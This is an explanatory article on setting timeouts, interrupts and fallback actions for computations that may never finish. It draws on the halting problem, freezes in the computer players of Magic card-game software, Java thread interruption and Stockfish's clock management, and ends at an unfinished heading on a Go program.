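# Timeouts and interrupts for AI decision procedures that may not terminate

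## Why a decision procedure may not stop, and what a timer adds

A decision procedure is a computation that outputs an action or a choice. Chess programs use one to pick a move, robots to plan a route, and language models to reason their way to an answer. (Logicians use the term more narrowly, for procedures that always finish.) Some of these computations take longer than anyone can wait, and some never finish. The usual remedy is a timeout, a rule that the system stops waiting for the computation after a set time or number of steps. The system then takes another action, called the fallback, in place of the missing decision. An interrupt is the signal that makes the running computation stop or hand over control.

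A short timeout makes the system throw away good decisions that were nearly ready, but lengthening it increases the risk that the system will freeze, failing to act in time because it is still computing. Setting the timer would be easy if there were a general way to tell in advance which computations will finish, but none exists.

### A search that runs for ever

A delivery robot in the hall of a small building needs a route to the store room. The hall's first door leads to an office, whose only exit is back to the hall, and the second door leads to the store room. The robot's planner uses depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before trying an alternative. The planner's path goes through the first door to the office, back to the hall, and through the first door again. This path keeps growing, so the second door is never tried, and the robot stays still while the planner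 searches. According to ArtInt's *3.5 Uninformed Search Strategies*, part of an online textbook, depth-first search may never stop when the graph, meaning the map of places and links, has cycles or infinitely many nodes.

A cycle check discards any path whose last node already appears earlier on that path. For depth-first search on a stored map, the extra work can be as low as a constant factor, according to ArtInt. With the check, the planner drops "hall, office, hall" and tries the second door. But if a programmer adds the time of day to each node so that the robot can plan around doors that lock at night, the hall at 9:00 and the hall at 9:01 become different nodes. No path then returns to an earlier node, so the check discards nothing and the planner again goes back and forth between the two rooms forever.

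Some computations run forever without ever repeating themselves. In *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, Hamkins and Nenu (2024) describe a program that searches for twin primes (pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13) and prints a digit for each new pair. Nobody knows whether the pairs run out. If they do, the program will keep testing larger numbers after the last pair and never print another digit. An observer watching it run could not tell this from a search that will eventually find another pair.

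### The halting problem

The halting problem is to find a single method that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. No such method exists. If one did, we could write a program *q* that takes a program *p* and uses the method to find out whether *p* would halt when given *p* itself as input. If the answer is yes, *q* loops forever; if it is no, *q* halts. When run on itself, *q* would then halt exactly if it does not halt, which is a contradiction. By Rice's theorem, the same is true of every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Textbooks usually credit the halting result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu find closely related results there, but neither the problem nor this argument, which Stephen Kleene gave in 1952. They still think it reasonable to credit Turing, with qualifications.

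Running a program can show that it halts but cannot in general show that it never will, and this asymmetry matters for timeouts. However long a program has run, the evidence also fits one that is about to finish. People who train language models on records of running code meet the same obstacle. *CWM* (2025), which describes one such model, observes that no finite record can show a run that never ends.

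A proof can sometimes show that a procedure will never stop, which watching it run cannot do. For the robot's first planner, a look at the map is enough, but such proofs can be hard to produce even where the right answer is easy to guess. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, gave language models 2,328 C programs from a software-verification contest and asked whether each one terminates on all inputs. GPT-5, a model from 2025, labelled the programs almost perfectly. For each program it called non-terminating, it also had to describe an infinite run, which a checking tool then tested. Among the programs that GPT-5 had correctly called non-terminating, only 41.4% of these descriptions passed. The contest's demanding format may explain some of the failures, and the models did not have to prove termination, so the study does not show which kind of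 proof is harder. Programs that test for termination also need a timeout, and the specialised tools in the comparison ran under a limit of 15 minutes of processor time.

Whether a program halts becomes decidable once there is a time limit, because a computer can find out whether the program halts within *T* steps by running it for *T* steps. Chaitin gives the example of a year in *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics*, where one can find out whether a program halts within a year by running it for a year.

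A forecaster that works for every decider must sometimes take longer than the decider it forecasts. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) shows this for deciders with a time limit *T*, where giving no answer by the limit counts as "no". Their decisions are computable, but suppose a forecaster could work out within time *T* what any decider will answer on any problem. A decider could then run the forecaster on itself and give the opposite answer, still within the limit, so the forecast would be wrong. Quick forecasts may still be possible for particular kinds of problem, but the result rules out a universal early-warning device that would make timers unnecessary.

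### Perfect cutoffs, and why they are rare

The cutoff is the value at which a timeout takes effect. For some very small classes of program, mathematicians know a cutoff that never stops a program that would have halted. One such class consists of small Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a short table of rules, with one row for each of its "states". Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved that among machines with five states and two symbols, started on a blank tape, the longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. Any of these machines still running after that many steps will run for ever, so a timeout can safely stop it.

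To establish that number, the collaborators had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. They relied mostly on specialised programs of the kind that *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes. Each program recognises one type of endless behaviour and otherwise returns "unknown". These programs all returned "unknown" for thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs.

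The method stalls at six states. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, count 1,094 machines that were not known either to halt or to run forever as of August 2026. One of them, Antihydra, amounts to a rule for updating two numbers, *a* and *b*, which start at 0 and 4. At each step, *a* goes up by 2 if *b* is even and down by 1 if *b* is odd, and *b* grows by roughly half. The machine halts if *b* is ever odd while *a* is 0, but nobody knows whether that happens. There is also a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is false. A perfect cutoff exists for every size of machine, but no algorithm can compute it for all sizes.

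Probability gives a weaker guarantee. *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, by Calude and Stay, begins with a toy machine that has eight programs, six of which halt. After 5 steps, two have halted and four of the remaining six will. After 8 steps, three of the remaining five will halt; after 14 steps, two of four; and after 16 steps, neither of the last two. The longer a program has run, the smaller its chance of ever stopping. Calude and Stay then show how to compute, for programs of any given length, a time after which that chance falls below any chosen level. To do this, they assume a computable probability distribution over running times in advance. An engineer has to get that distribution from measurements, and it may change when the system meets harder problems.

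A real computer, unlike a Turing machine with its endless tape, has finite memory and therefore finitely many states. A deterministic program without outside input must either halt or return to an earlier state and repeat forever, so halting is decidable in principle, but in practice there are far too many states to check. A single 64-bit counter takes about 585 years to run through its values at a billion steps a second, and a million bits of memory have more than 10^300,000 states. Loops can also start late. Blanchard and colleagues report that one of the thirteen awkward five-state machines enters its loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. And a program that reads a sensor or a network may return to the same state, receive different input and carry on differently, so a repeated state doesn't prove that it will run forever.

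### The parts of a timeout

Since nobody can tell beforehand which computations will stop, designers put a timer on all of them. A working timeout needs a clock, the ability to stop the computation, and a fallback action, and each can fail separately.

The timer may count seconds, steps or, for a language model, tokens (the units of text that the model produces one after another). Counting steps gives the same result on a slow computer as on a fast one, which helps with testing. But real-world deadlines are in seconds, and a step limit that was safe on the developer's machine may allow far too much time on a busy one.

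A timer can stop a program through a forced or a cooperative interrupt. In a forced interrupt, a hardware timer returns the processor to the operating system, which can suspend or end the program whatever it is doing. In a cooperative interrupt, the timer only sets a flag, and the program has to check the flag from time to time and stop itself. This lets the program finish writing a file or return the best plan it has found, but it can fail when the program is stuck in an endless loop, which is when a stop is most needed. If the robot's planner checks the flag each time it enters a new room, and the loop is inside the routine that measures the distance between two rooms, the planner never reaches the next check. A forced interrupt does stop that loop, but it may leave a half-written file or a robot arm halfway through a movement. A common compromise is to set the flag first and force a stop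 if the program is still running a little later.

The fallback must be ready when the timer expires, and it must finish quickly, since a second open-ended search might not stop either. The robot could repeat yesterday's route or stay where it is. Randomised solvers often restart from scratch. Anytime algorithms provide their own fallback because they have a usable answer whenever they are stopped. Doing nothing is also a fallback, even if nobody chose it. Lloyd gives the example of a dog deciding whether to flee, who must fight if she has not decided by a certain point.

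### Two errors, and how to price them

Any imperfect cutoff risks two errors. The system may stop a computation that was about to succeed, or it may keep waiting for one that never will. Lowering the cutoff makes the first error more frequent, and raising it means the second wastes more time.

The two mistakes are seldom equally harmful. In the contest that Sultan and colleagues used, a tool loses 32 points for declaring that an endless program terminates, the mistake that would keep someone waiting, and 16 points for declaring that a terminating program is endless. It loses no points for answering "unknown". These penalties suit software checking, where an infinite loop in a released product can bring down a service, but other applications need their own.

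For example, a procedure might finish in 1 second with probability 0.90, in 60 seconds with probability 0.09, and never with probability 0.01. A finished decision is worth 10 and the fallback is worth 4. Only cutoffs of 1 second and 60 seconds are worth considering, because a cutoff between them or beyond 60 seconds adds delay without producing more finished decisions.

With the 1-second cutoff, the result is worth 0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × 4 = 9.40 on average, minus the value lost to one second's delay. With the 60-second cutoff, it is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 4 = 9.94, but the average delay rises to 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 60 = 6.9 seconds.

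| Cutoff | Value before delay | Average delay | Net value if a second costs 0.1 | Net value if a second costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 9.40 | 1 second | 9.30 | 9.35 |
| 60 seconds | 9.94 | 6.9 seconds | 9.25 | 9.595 |

So the better cutoff depends on the time penalty, although the procedure is the same. Of the runs still going at one second, nine in ten will finish at 60 seconds, and each of those gains 6 over the fallback, so waiting gains 5.4 on average before the time penalty. The extra 59 seconds subtract 5.9 at the higher penalty and 2.95 at the lower. The two cutoffs do equally well at a penalty of about 0.092 a second.

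Without a cutoff, the expected delay is infinite because one run in a hundred never ends. Any fixed penalty per second of delay, however small, therefore makes the expected penalty infinite too. Someone who tried the procedure a dozen times would probably not encounter such a run.

The best cutoff also depends on the quality of the fallback and the difficulty of the problems. If the time penalty stays at 0.05 per second but the fallback's value rises from 4 to 9, the short cutoff is better again, by 9.85 to 9.645, because stopping early now loses less. If the fallback stays at 4 but the problems get harder, so that 5% of runs never finish and 5% take a minute, the long cutoff's lead shrinks to almost nothing, 9.355 against 9.35. A designer relying on last year's measurements would miss this change.

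The calculation also assumes that every second of delay matters equally, which is often wrong. A robot in front of closing lift doors may be able to deliberate for three seconds without harm but miss the lift if it takes a fourth. In such cases, the cutoff has to come early enough for the fallback to finish before the deadline.

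## Computer players of Magic: The Gathering that freeze

A match of the card game *Magic: The Gathering* can go on forever. Players build their decks from more than 20,000 cards, many of which have triggered abilities, instructions of the form "whenever this happens, do that". One trigger can set off another. The card Oblivion Ring, for example, removes another card from the table when it arrives and brings that card back when it leaves. Suppose a match has three Oblivion Rings and nothing else they can remove, and the first has already removed the second. When the third arrives, it has to remove the first, which brings back the second. The second then has to remove the third, which brings back the first, and the three cards keep replacing one another forever.

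A cycle check would catch this loop, but it would miss one in which a player also gained a point of life each time. A better check could allow for rising life totals, but no check can detect every endless game, because a game of Magic can be as hard to predict as any computer program.

### A computer made of cards

In *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete*, Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019) built a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, out of tournament-legal cards. With a lucky draw, a player, Alice, can set it up on the first turn of a game against Bob. From then on neither player has any choices, and Alice wins if and only if the program halts.

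The machine's tape consists of tokens that represent creatures. Each creature has two numbers, power and toughness, and dies when its toughness falls to zero. The token at the machine's current position is a 2/2, its neighbours are 3/3, the next ones out are 4/4, and so on. Green tokens lie to the left of the current position and white ones to the right. Each token's creature type, one of 18 from Aetherborn to Sliver, represents one of the 18 symbols that can be written on the tape.

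Triggered abilities make up the program. The card Rotlung Reanimator creates a black Zombie whenever a Cleric dies, and other cards let Alice replace words in its text. She makes many copies and edits each one differently. One copy reads, in effect, "Whenever an Aetherborn dies, create a 2/2 white Sliver", which makes the machine replace symbol 1 with symbol 18 and move left. The machine needs 36 such rules, one for each symbol in each of its two states.

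Alice reads the tape by casting a spell that takes 2 from every creature's power and toughness for the turn, which kills only the 2/2. Its death triggers the one matching rule, which creates the replacement token. Her next spell adds 2 to every token on the side the machine is moving away from, and a later one takes 1 from every token on both sides, so the tokens ahead move one place closer and those behind move one place further away. The rule cards for the two states alternately vanish and reappear. A step lasts four turns if the machine stays in the same state and three if it changes, so that the right set of cards is present when the next step begins.

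Alice is forced to cast these spells. One card makes each player play a card from their hand at the start of the turn, and Alice only ever has one in hand. Another puts each spell she has cast at the bottom of her deck, so the same few spells repeat in order. Her only land, the source of mana for casting spells, stays unusable, and neither player can attack. Bob has no cards and skips his draws. The 2019 version uses only mandatory effects, whereas Churchill's 2012 version needed four players and included effects that a player "may" use, so a player could break the machine by declining.

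When the program halts, a rule creates a creature in blue, the one colour Alice lacks, which lets one of her spells win the game. If the program never halts, the game is a draw under rule 104.4b of the official rules, which covers endless loops of forced actions. A program that could always work out the result of such a game would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such program can exist, even though neither player has a decision left to make. A referee has the same difficulty in applying rule 104.4b, because there is no general method for finding out that a game is endless.

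A loop that a player can choose to leave doesn't cause a draw. Instead, the player who wants to repeat it normally names a number of repetitions, and play continues from the resulting position. Churchill and colleagues note that tournament rules also let the players skip the laborious part if they agree on the position before and after it. Human players set their own cutoff by naming a number, but a computer player that treats each repetition as a new option has no cutoff unless its programmer supplies one.

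In *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic*, a 2020 follow-up, the players can feed numbers into the machine, which then searches for a solution to an equation containing those numbers. This makes working out who wins with best play harder than the halting problem. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) makes the original claim about a newer card game.

These machines are too slow to matter in an ordinary match. Howe and Churchill (2024), in *A Programming Language Embedded in Magic*, report that an optimised program for the 2019 machine took 3,958,876,878 rounds of play to add 1 and 1. No simulation could establish how long the game would last for 2 plus 3. Their own design is far faster, running roughly one instruction per round, and can prompt the players for input. Except at those prompts, a player can stop it only by conceding.

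Computer players freeze for more ordinary reasons, such as an action they can repeat without limit or a crowded table with too many possible moves.

### XMage and the request for a dumb move

XMage is an open-source program that enforces the rules for over 25,000 cards and offers computer opponents. Treebeardz (2020) reported in a November forum post, *Computer AI locking up and consuming all(12G) of RAM?*, that these opponents sometimes stopped responding. In a game between computer players, when an ability was waiting to take effect, processor use rose to 95% and the program filled all 12 gigabytes of memory it was allowed.

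JayDi, one of XMage's developers, replied that some rare cards could break the AI, for instance by letting it repeat an action without limit. He advised restarting the server, finding the card, removing it from the deck and reporting it. Treebeardz doubted that a single card was the cause, because the freezes happened all the time, though never early in a game. He asked for a rule that would force the AI to act after a certain time, since he would rather see it "make a dumb move" than sit in an endless loop.

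JayDi then wrote that the AI took at most 20 to 25 seconds over a move, and that each lower difficulty level would shorten this by two or three seconds. JayDi added that if the game stayed frozen for too long, the AI had found a broken card, and if it recovered, there had just been many moves to calculate. The player therefore has to guess how long to wait before deciding that the game is stuck.

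If the AI had a 25-second limit, it is unclear why anyone had to restart the server. The timer may have expired without stopping the search, or the loop may have been in a part of the program that the timer didn't cover. Memory may also have run out first. A search that stores every position it reaches can use up 12 gigabytes well before the time limit, and a Java program that is short of memory spends much of its time trying to free some, which would keep the processor busy. A search like this one therefore needs a memory limit as well as a time limit.

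XMage's developers worked on the problem for years. *AI and images download, Tarkir set and 350+ new cards* (2025), the notes for an April 2025 release, lists "AI freezes" among the fixes. *Reworked AI, bracket/edh levels, and ~1200 new cards* (2025), published that October, reports that the developers fully reworked how the AI chooses targets, to make it faster and more stable. According to *Hotfixes for DFT cards*, a page of project news, they also had the AI choose blockers using simplified simulations of one creature against another. Such simplifications reduce the number of positions to examine, so the AI reaches its time limit less often.

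### Forge and the sixty-seven triggers

Players of Forge, another open-source Magic program, describe long waits more often than endless loops. *A few problems* (tenebroleso, 2019) describes games with several opponents that slowed to more than a minute per action and then seemed to freeze completely. *Any method to debug long "Waiting for opponent..." delays?* (elricod, 2023) reports waits of 15 to 20 seconds for each ability to take effect, sometimes with 30 abilities waiting. At that rate, 30 abilities would take seven and a half to ten minutes.

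The waits multiply because of how Magic handles abilities. Triggered abilities go onto a pile called the stack and take effect one at a time. Every player gets a chance to respond before each one takes effect, so 30 triggers mean at least 30 decisions for each computer opponent, even if the right choice is to do nothing every time.

Forge's developers later added an AI timeout. In *AI extremely slow when player has many permanents*, issue 6726 on the project's GitHub page, a player thanked them and wrote that the timeout had definitely made the AI faster. But as he wrote, he was waiting for 67 triggers at about 10 seconds each, or about 670 seconds in all. He thought his opponents couldn't respond, because they had empty hands and only lands on the table.

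He had chosen a limit of five seconds, the lowest available, and asked whether it applied to these decisions and, if so, why the AI was taking twice as long. He had more than one opponent, so two of them using five seconds each would explain the delay, but this is a guess. He also asked for a one-second setting and a "kill switch" that would skip identical triggers after a player had let several pass.

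A limit on each decision does not limit the total wait. Even if the AI had kept to five seconds per trigger, 67 triggers would have taken 335 seconds, or 67 seconds with a one-second limit. A shared limit of 20 seconds for the whole stack would leave about 0.3 seconds for each trigger. The AI could save more time by checking whether it has any legal response before it starts to search. In the position the player described, this check might have removed the wait.

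The kill switch would save time by reusing an earlier answer, but that answer may no longer be right. If the AI loses one point of life with each trigger, it may be right to ignore the first forty but lose the game by ignoring the forty-first. To prevent this, the program could recompute the answer whenever the AI's life drops below some level or a new response becomes available.

Some apparent cases of long thinking have other causes. In *Computer is thinking* (2009), silly freak found an error message from the AI's code behind a screen saying that the computer was thinking. In 2014, a user in the thread *Card AI (Improvements) Requests* described a similar error that froze the game when the AI used a certain card, forcing him to restart the program. A timer in a separate part of the program can help with such errors, because it only has to detect that no answer has come, but it doesn't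 help with slowness outside the AI. In *Cleanup and hoping to increase performance*, Sloth (2012) looked for the cause of a general slowdown in Forge and found that switching off the AI's choice of spells made little difference.

### Searching the first moves first

An AI that times out also needs a reasonable move to fall back on, and the order in which it searches affects how good that move is. Myrd (2016), in *Simulation-based AI*, described an experimental AI for Forge. For every spell or ability it could use, and every possible set of targets, the program copies the game, makes the move in the copy and scores the result. It then does the same for the moves that could follow, up to a fixed depth.

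The number of possibilities grows quickly. With six spells in hand and five possible targets for each, the AI has 30 options for its first spell, 25 for the second and 20 for the third, so it has to simulate 15,000 sequences of three spells.

Myrd's AI searched depth-first, following each opening move to the depth limit before looking at the next. If a timer stops such a search halfway, the AI may have studied 15 of 30 opening moves in detail and never looked at the others. It can still play the best move found so far, but it may have missed an obvious winning move. Myrd proposed breadth-first search, which scores all 30 opening moves before considering any second move. The AI could then stop at a fixed time and return its best result so far, as chess engines do.

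Breadth-first search needs much more memory than depth-first search, which keeps only one copy of the game for each level of depth, three in this example. Breadth-first search keeps every position it has yet to extend, which comes to 750 after two spells and 15,000 after three. If each copy took up one megabyte, the 15,000 positions would need about 15 gigabytes. Another participant in the discussion, timmermac, believed that the desktop version required 2 gigabytes and doubted that phones had enough memory. Myrd also expected memory problems unless the AI discarded bad moves early, but he still thought the change was right.

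He had also found that about 80% of the running time went into copying cards, because the program rebuilt each card from its printed text. Eliminating the copying would make the search up to five times as fast. In *Traversable Game State/Engine Code*, Forge's programmers discussed recording each change so the program could undo it. This would avoid most of the copying, but someone would have to rewrite every effect in the game.

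Changing the order of search doesn't help if a single simulated move never finishes. A depth limit doesn't prevent this, because it counts the AI's own choices, and one choice can set off an endless chain of triggers, as with the three Oblivion Rings. Churchill and colleagues conjectured that a computer can always work out the next position after a legal move, but a proof would seem to require going through every card. Even for the conjecture, they had to require players to write numbers in binary, because one combination of cards turns the game into a contest to name the bigger number. The timer therefore has to be able to stop both the AI's search and the rules engine, the part of the program that carries out moves.

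### Why Java makes stopping difficult

XMage and Forge are both written in Java. A Java program can run several threads, which are separate lines of execution that share memory, so one thread can search for a move while another tracks the time and interrupts the search when time runs out. But Java's interrupts are cooperative, so the search has to check for them and stop itself. An interrupt wakes a sleeping or waiting thread with an error, but a thread that is busy calculating keeps running.

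Lincoln Baxter encountered this problem in a Red Hat programming tool that is also named Forge but is unrelated to the card game. In *Furnace proxies should attempt to honor Thread interrupted state*, he wrote that there was no real way to force a running command to halt. He proposed that the tool check for interrupts for the command whenever a call passed through one of the tool's intermediate layers. A command that never makes such a call would keep running.

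Programmers therefore have to put checks wherever the program might spend a long time. Groovy, a related language, can add them automatically. According to Groovy's *TimedInterruptibleASTTransformation*, this feature puts a timer check in every loop and, by default, an interrupt check at the start of each method (a named block of code). In a Magic program, the code for individual cards would need checks too, because the AI runs that code whenever it simulates a move. One unchecked loop in one card is enough to keep the search running past the time limit. That would fit JayDi's advice to look for a single broken card, although he did not say where in XMage the loops occurred.

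Another approach is to stop waiting and let the search run on. Java's CompletableFuture, an object that stands for a result still to come, can supply a default answer after a set time. But OpenJDK's *Class CompletableFuture&lt;T&gt;* explains that it has no direct control over the computation that produces the result. The player sees the AI pass promptly while the abandoned search continues to use processor time and memory. If this happened for each of 67 triggers, the program could accumulate 67 abandoned searches, which would slow later decisions.

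Java once had a command, Thread.stop, that killed a thread at whatever point it had reached. Java's designers advised against it from the late 1990s, and since Java 20 it has only produced an error. It was unsafe because threads share memory. Suppose the AI's thread is moving a creature from the table to the discard pile, which means deleting it from one list and adding it to another. If the thread is killed between the two steps, the creature is in neither list. A lock normally keeps other threads away from the lists until the change is complete, but killing the thread releases the lock, and the rest of the program continues with a card missing. The problem may only become visible many turns later, when another card's effect refers to that creature.

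A cooperative interrupt lets the thread finish the change before it stops. AILibs' *Class Interrupter*, part of a Java library for AI, generally forbids programmers to interrupt threads directly and requires a managed interrupt instead. This records the interrupt's sender, time and reason, and the code in the interrupted thread determines how to proceed. This protects the data, but it works only if the code that may have gone wrong still responds correctly to the interrupt.

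If the AI works on a private copy of the game, a forced stop does less harm because the program can throw the damaged copy away. Anything the copy shares with the real game, such as a list of cards, remains at risk. Running the AI as a separate process avoids this, since the operating system gives each process its own memory and can kill one without affecting another. The program then has to send the position to the AI and receive the move in return, which can be slow. The developers of the strategy game 0 A.D. at Wildfire Games had planned to run the AI in a separate thread so that a slow AI would not hold up the rest of the game, but copying the game every turn proved difficult and slow, so they put the AI back in the main thread.

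### Whose time the clock should count

When the computer player in Forge is slow, the person has to wait. In a timed match between two people, a similar delay can make a player run out of time and lose. MTG Arena, the official online version of Magic, gives each player a limited reserve of extra time, and several users have complained that it deducted time from the wrong player.

In *Players with excessive triggers on the stack...*, a user describes an opponent who sets off an enormous number of triggers. The opponent's time reserve runs out first, and the game begins to choose responses automatically. According to the user, the game then treats the waiting player as the active one and uses up that player's reserve until the waiting player loses. A second user, in *Erroneous timer application*, lost after about five minutes of an opponent's triggers.

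A comment on the second report gives a timeline from a video. The opponent's life total rises from 518 to more than 750 through hundreds of small gains. The waiting player's bonus time starts to run after 12 seconds, and at 1:19 a warning appears that the player must act or concede. The opponent's turn ends at 2:45, and within six seconds the waiting player has lost without playing a card.

These complaints come from people who had just lost, and Arena's clock may have been following a rule they couldn't see. Under the rules of Magic, the waiting player can respond to every trigger, so the program may have been timing hundreds of tiny decisions. One user mentions having to press the space bar endlessly, which fits this explanation. But according to the comment with the timeline, the player never had a chance to act. In either case, the clock did not distinguish between a player who was thinking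 and one who was watching animations.

Taking the time from the player who started the triggers seems fairer, and the complainants ask for it. But that player may have made one quick and legal move, and most of the delay may come from the program's animations. The clock could instead stop while the program carries out moves, but this allows a different abuse. *Timer Systems in Game Design*, a forum post, describes how Konami's card game Duel Links originally stopped its timer during moves, so a player could keep the opponent waiting by making moves for as long as they liked. Konami later changed the clock to run whether or not the player was making a move. According to the post, players can now run out of time during the opponent's turn, because they only get time back when their own turn begins.

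A single clock is meant both to make players decide promptly and to keep long chains of triggers from holding up the match. To encourage prompt decisions, a player's clock should run only while that player has a real choice to make, and the program's processing time should count against neither player. Preventing delays from long chains of triggers requires a limit on repetition. As in tabletop play, the player who starts a loop could name how many times to repeat it, and the program could show the result at once, pausing only if the opponent wants to respond.

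## Chess engines that always have a move ready

A complete search of chess would eventually finish, because the rules end any game that goes on too long without a capture or a pawn move. But if each position has about 30 legal moves and each side makes 40 moves, there are about 30^80 possible games, a number with 119 digits. A chess engine therefore searches only some moves ahead and estimates which side has the better position. It must also have a move ready whenever its time runs out.

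Myrd's AI for Forge could use either depth-first search, which might never reach the winning move, or breadth-first search, which kept thousands of copies of the game in memory. Chess engines avoid both problems with iterative deepening, a series of depth-first searches that each go one step deeper than the last.

### Starting again, one step deeper

At depth 1, the engine tries each of its 30 moves, scores the resulting positions and stores the best move. At depth 2, it starts again and also tries every reply by the opponent. Suppose the depth-1 search chose to take a pawn with the queen. The depth-2 search finds that another pawn can take the queen, so the engine stores a quiet knight move instead. If time runs out during the depth-3 search, the engine plays the knight move. The Chessprogramming wiki's *CPW-Engine search*, which presents code from a small teaching engine, labels the stored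 value "move to be returned when search runs out of time".

Most engines would avoid losing the queen even at depth 1. When they reach the depth limit, they keep examining captures until the position is quiet, then score it. This extra search has to end, since there are at most 30 pieces to capture.

Starting again at each depth adds little work, because the last search is much larger than all the earlier ones combined. With 30 moves in every position, a search to depth 6 ends in 30^6 = 729,000,000 positions. The searches to depths 1 to 5 end in 30 + 900 + 27,000 + 810,000 + 24,300,000 = 25,137,930 positions in total, which adds 3.4%. In general, with *b* moves in each position, the earlier searches add about 1/(*b* − 1) of the work of the last one.

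Repeating the earlier searches adds relatively more work in a real engine, because the engine skips most of these positions. If it has already found a move that keeps the game level, and one reply to the next candidate wins its queen, it can reject that candidate without looking at the other 29 replies. This method, alpha-beta search, works best when the engine examines good moves first. With perfect ordering, a depth-6 search scores only 53,999 final positions instead of 729 million. Each extra step then multiplies the work by about 5.5 on average instead of 30, and the earlier searches add about 22%. If further pruning reduced the factor to 2, the earlier searches together would take as much work as the last one.

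Earlier, shallower searches help the engine order the moves well in later ones. The engine starts each new search with the best move from the previous one, and it keeps a table of results that later searches can reuse. A deep search that started from nothing would have little information about which moves to try first, and might easily take longer than the whole series of searches.

### What an interrupted search leaves behind

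In a 2025 copy of its source code, the open-source chess engine Stockfish keeps a list of its possible moves with their scores. If time runs out in the middle of a search, the list is still valid, but moves that the new search did not reach keep their places from the previous search.

An engine can also use the finished part of an interrupted search. If it has fully examined the old best move and one alternative at the new depth, and the alternative scored better, it can play the alternative. But partial results can be misleading. The engine might find that the old best move gets it checkmated, then run out of time before examining any others. Another move might avoid the mate, or all the others might lose faster. In such cases Stockfish goes back to the last move and score it stored from an uninterrupted search.

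This works only if a move is already stored, so Stockfish's timer cannot stop the search until depth 1 is complete. Depth 1 normally takes a tiny fraction of a second, but until it finishes, the engine can freeze like any other program.

### Dividing the clock

A chess player usually has a fixed amount of time for the whole game and loses if it runs out, so each second spent on one move leaves less time for later ones. Stockfish sets two limits before each search, a target time and a hard maximum. It also keeps a reserve for delays in communication.

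Stockfish sets the target as if about 50 moves remained. It adds the time bonuses for those moves to the time on its clock, subtracts the reserve, and takes a share of the result that depends on how many moves have been played and how much time is left. In a ten-minute game without bonuses, the 2025 formulas give a target of 15.5 seconds for White's first move, about 2.6% of the clock. If White still has five minutes at move 31, the target is 16.1 seconds, or 5.4% of the remaining time. The target rises by a quarter if the engine is allowed to search during the opponent's turn.

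The hard maximum is at most about 6.7 times the target, or 104 seconds for that first move. It must also stay below about 82.5% of the time left on the clock, so that one difficult decision cannot use it all.

The reserve is a setting called Move Overhead, which covers the time a move takes to travel through the network and the program that displays the board while the engine's clock is running. *UCI & Commands*, a page of Stockfish's documentation, gives the default as 10 milliseconds and warns that users may need more to avoid losing on time. In the forum thread *Move overhead*, Andreas Matthies, writing as RubiChess, explains that Stockfish reserves this amount for every expected move, whereas his own engine does so more or less only for the next one. At the default, Stockfish reserves about half a second in total. If a user raised the setting to one second in a one-minute game, Stockfish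 would reserve 52.5 of its 60 seconds and play almost instantly.

A simpler rule is to spend 5% of the remaining time on each move. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero did this, and Leela Chess Zero, another engine, can do the same. In a ten-minute game, this gives 30 seconds for the first move, about 11 seconds for the twenty-first and about 4 seconds for the forty-first. The calculated times never add up to more than the time on the clock, but they become very short in a long endgame.

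### Reading the clock often enough

Stockfish uses a cooperative interrupt, like the Java programs that play Magic. The main thread reads the clock once every 512 times it calls the search routine. If the time is up, it sets a flag, which every thread checks at each new position, and the threads stop. At a million positions a second, the main thread reads the clock about every half a millisecond, which is frequent but takes little compute. If something slows the search down, though, it also reads the clock less often.

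Endgame tablebases caused this problem. An engine can look up a position in these large files, which contain the correct result of every position with only a few pieces left, instead of searching it. Reading a file from a spinning disk took about 10 milliseconds, as Stockfish developer Joost VandeVondele wrote in a note reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20181120-0700* (2018). The engine could make up to 4,000 such reads between clock checks. That could take 40 seconds, while the engine's default time reserve was 30 milliseconds. The developers made the engine check the clock after every read.

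Stockfish lost another game at the Top Chess Engine Championship, a tournament between programs, because of slow tablebases. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250224-1815* (2025) gives VandeVondele's explanation. The main thread examined fewer than 512 positions in over a second, so it never reached its next clock check. Stockfish also checks the elapsed time after each completed depth, but it compared that time only with an adjusted target. Several multipliers had raised the target above the hard maximum, so this check did not stop the search either. The fix was to use the lower of the two limits.

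The developers tested the repair in 136,832 games to check that it did not weaken the engine. The test system had no slow tablebases, so it could not reproduce the original failure, which is why extensive testing on ordinary machines had not revealed it.

Crafty, an older engine, stops in two stages. After a first time limit, it doesn't start searching any new first moves but lets current searches finish, according to a comment in Debian's copy of its code. If the search reaches a hard limit, it ends immediately. The time between the two limits gives Crafty a chance to finish a comparison that is nearly complete.

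### Thinking longer about hard moves

Stockfish adjusts its target time after each completed depth. It multiplies the target by up to about 1.68 if the position looks worse than it did before, and by as little as 0.58 if the evaluation is steady or rising. It also allows about twice as much time if the best move has changed within the last eight depths as it does if the best move has stayed the same for longer. Very recent changes add more time. If the previous move was easy, Stockfish also spends some of the time it saved there on the current move.

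Suppose the target is 15.5 seconds and the previous move was easy. If the evaluation is steady and the best move has not changed for a long time, Stockfish stops after the first depth it completes past about 8 seconds. If the evaluation has fallen sharply and the best move has just changed once in every thread, the same formula gives about 143 seconds, so the hard maximum of 104 seconds applies.

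Stockfish can also stop at about two-thirds of the adjusted time if at least 97% of the search has gone into one move. When it has only one legal move, it takes no more than half a second, for the benefit of viewers according to a comment in the code. Once slightly more than half of the time has gone, it increases the depth more slowly, presumably because a full extra step would be unlikely to finish.

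The developers keep tuning these numbers in test games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260426-0735* (2026) reports a simpler formula for the stability of the best move and no measurable harm from it in over 270,000 games. Code in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260904-1042* (2026) still computes the target as a share of the time left.

### An experiment with a Go program

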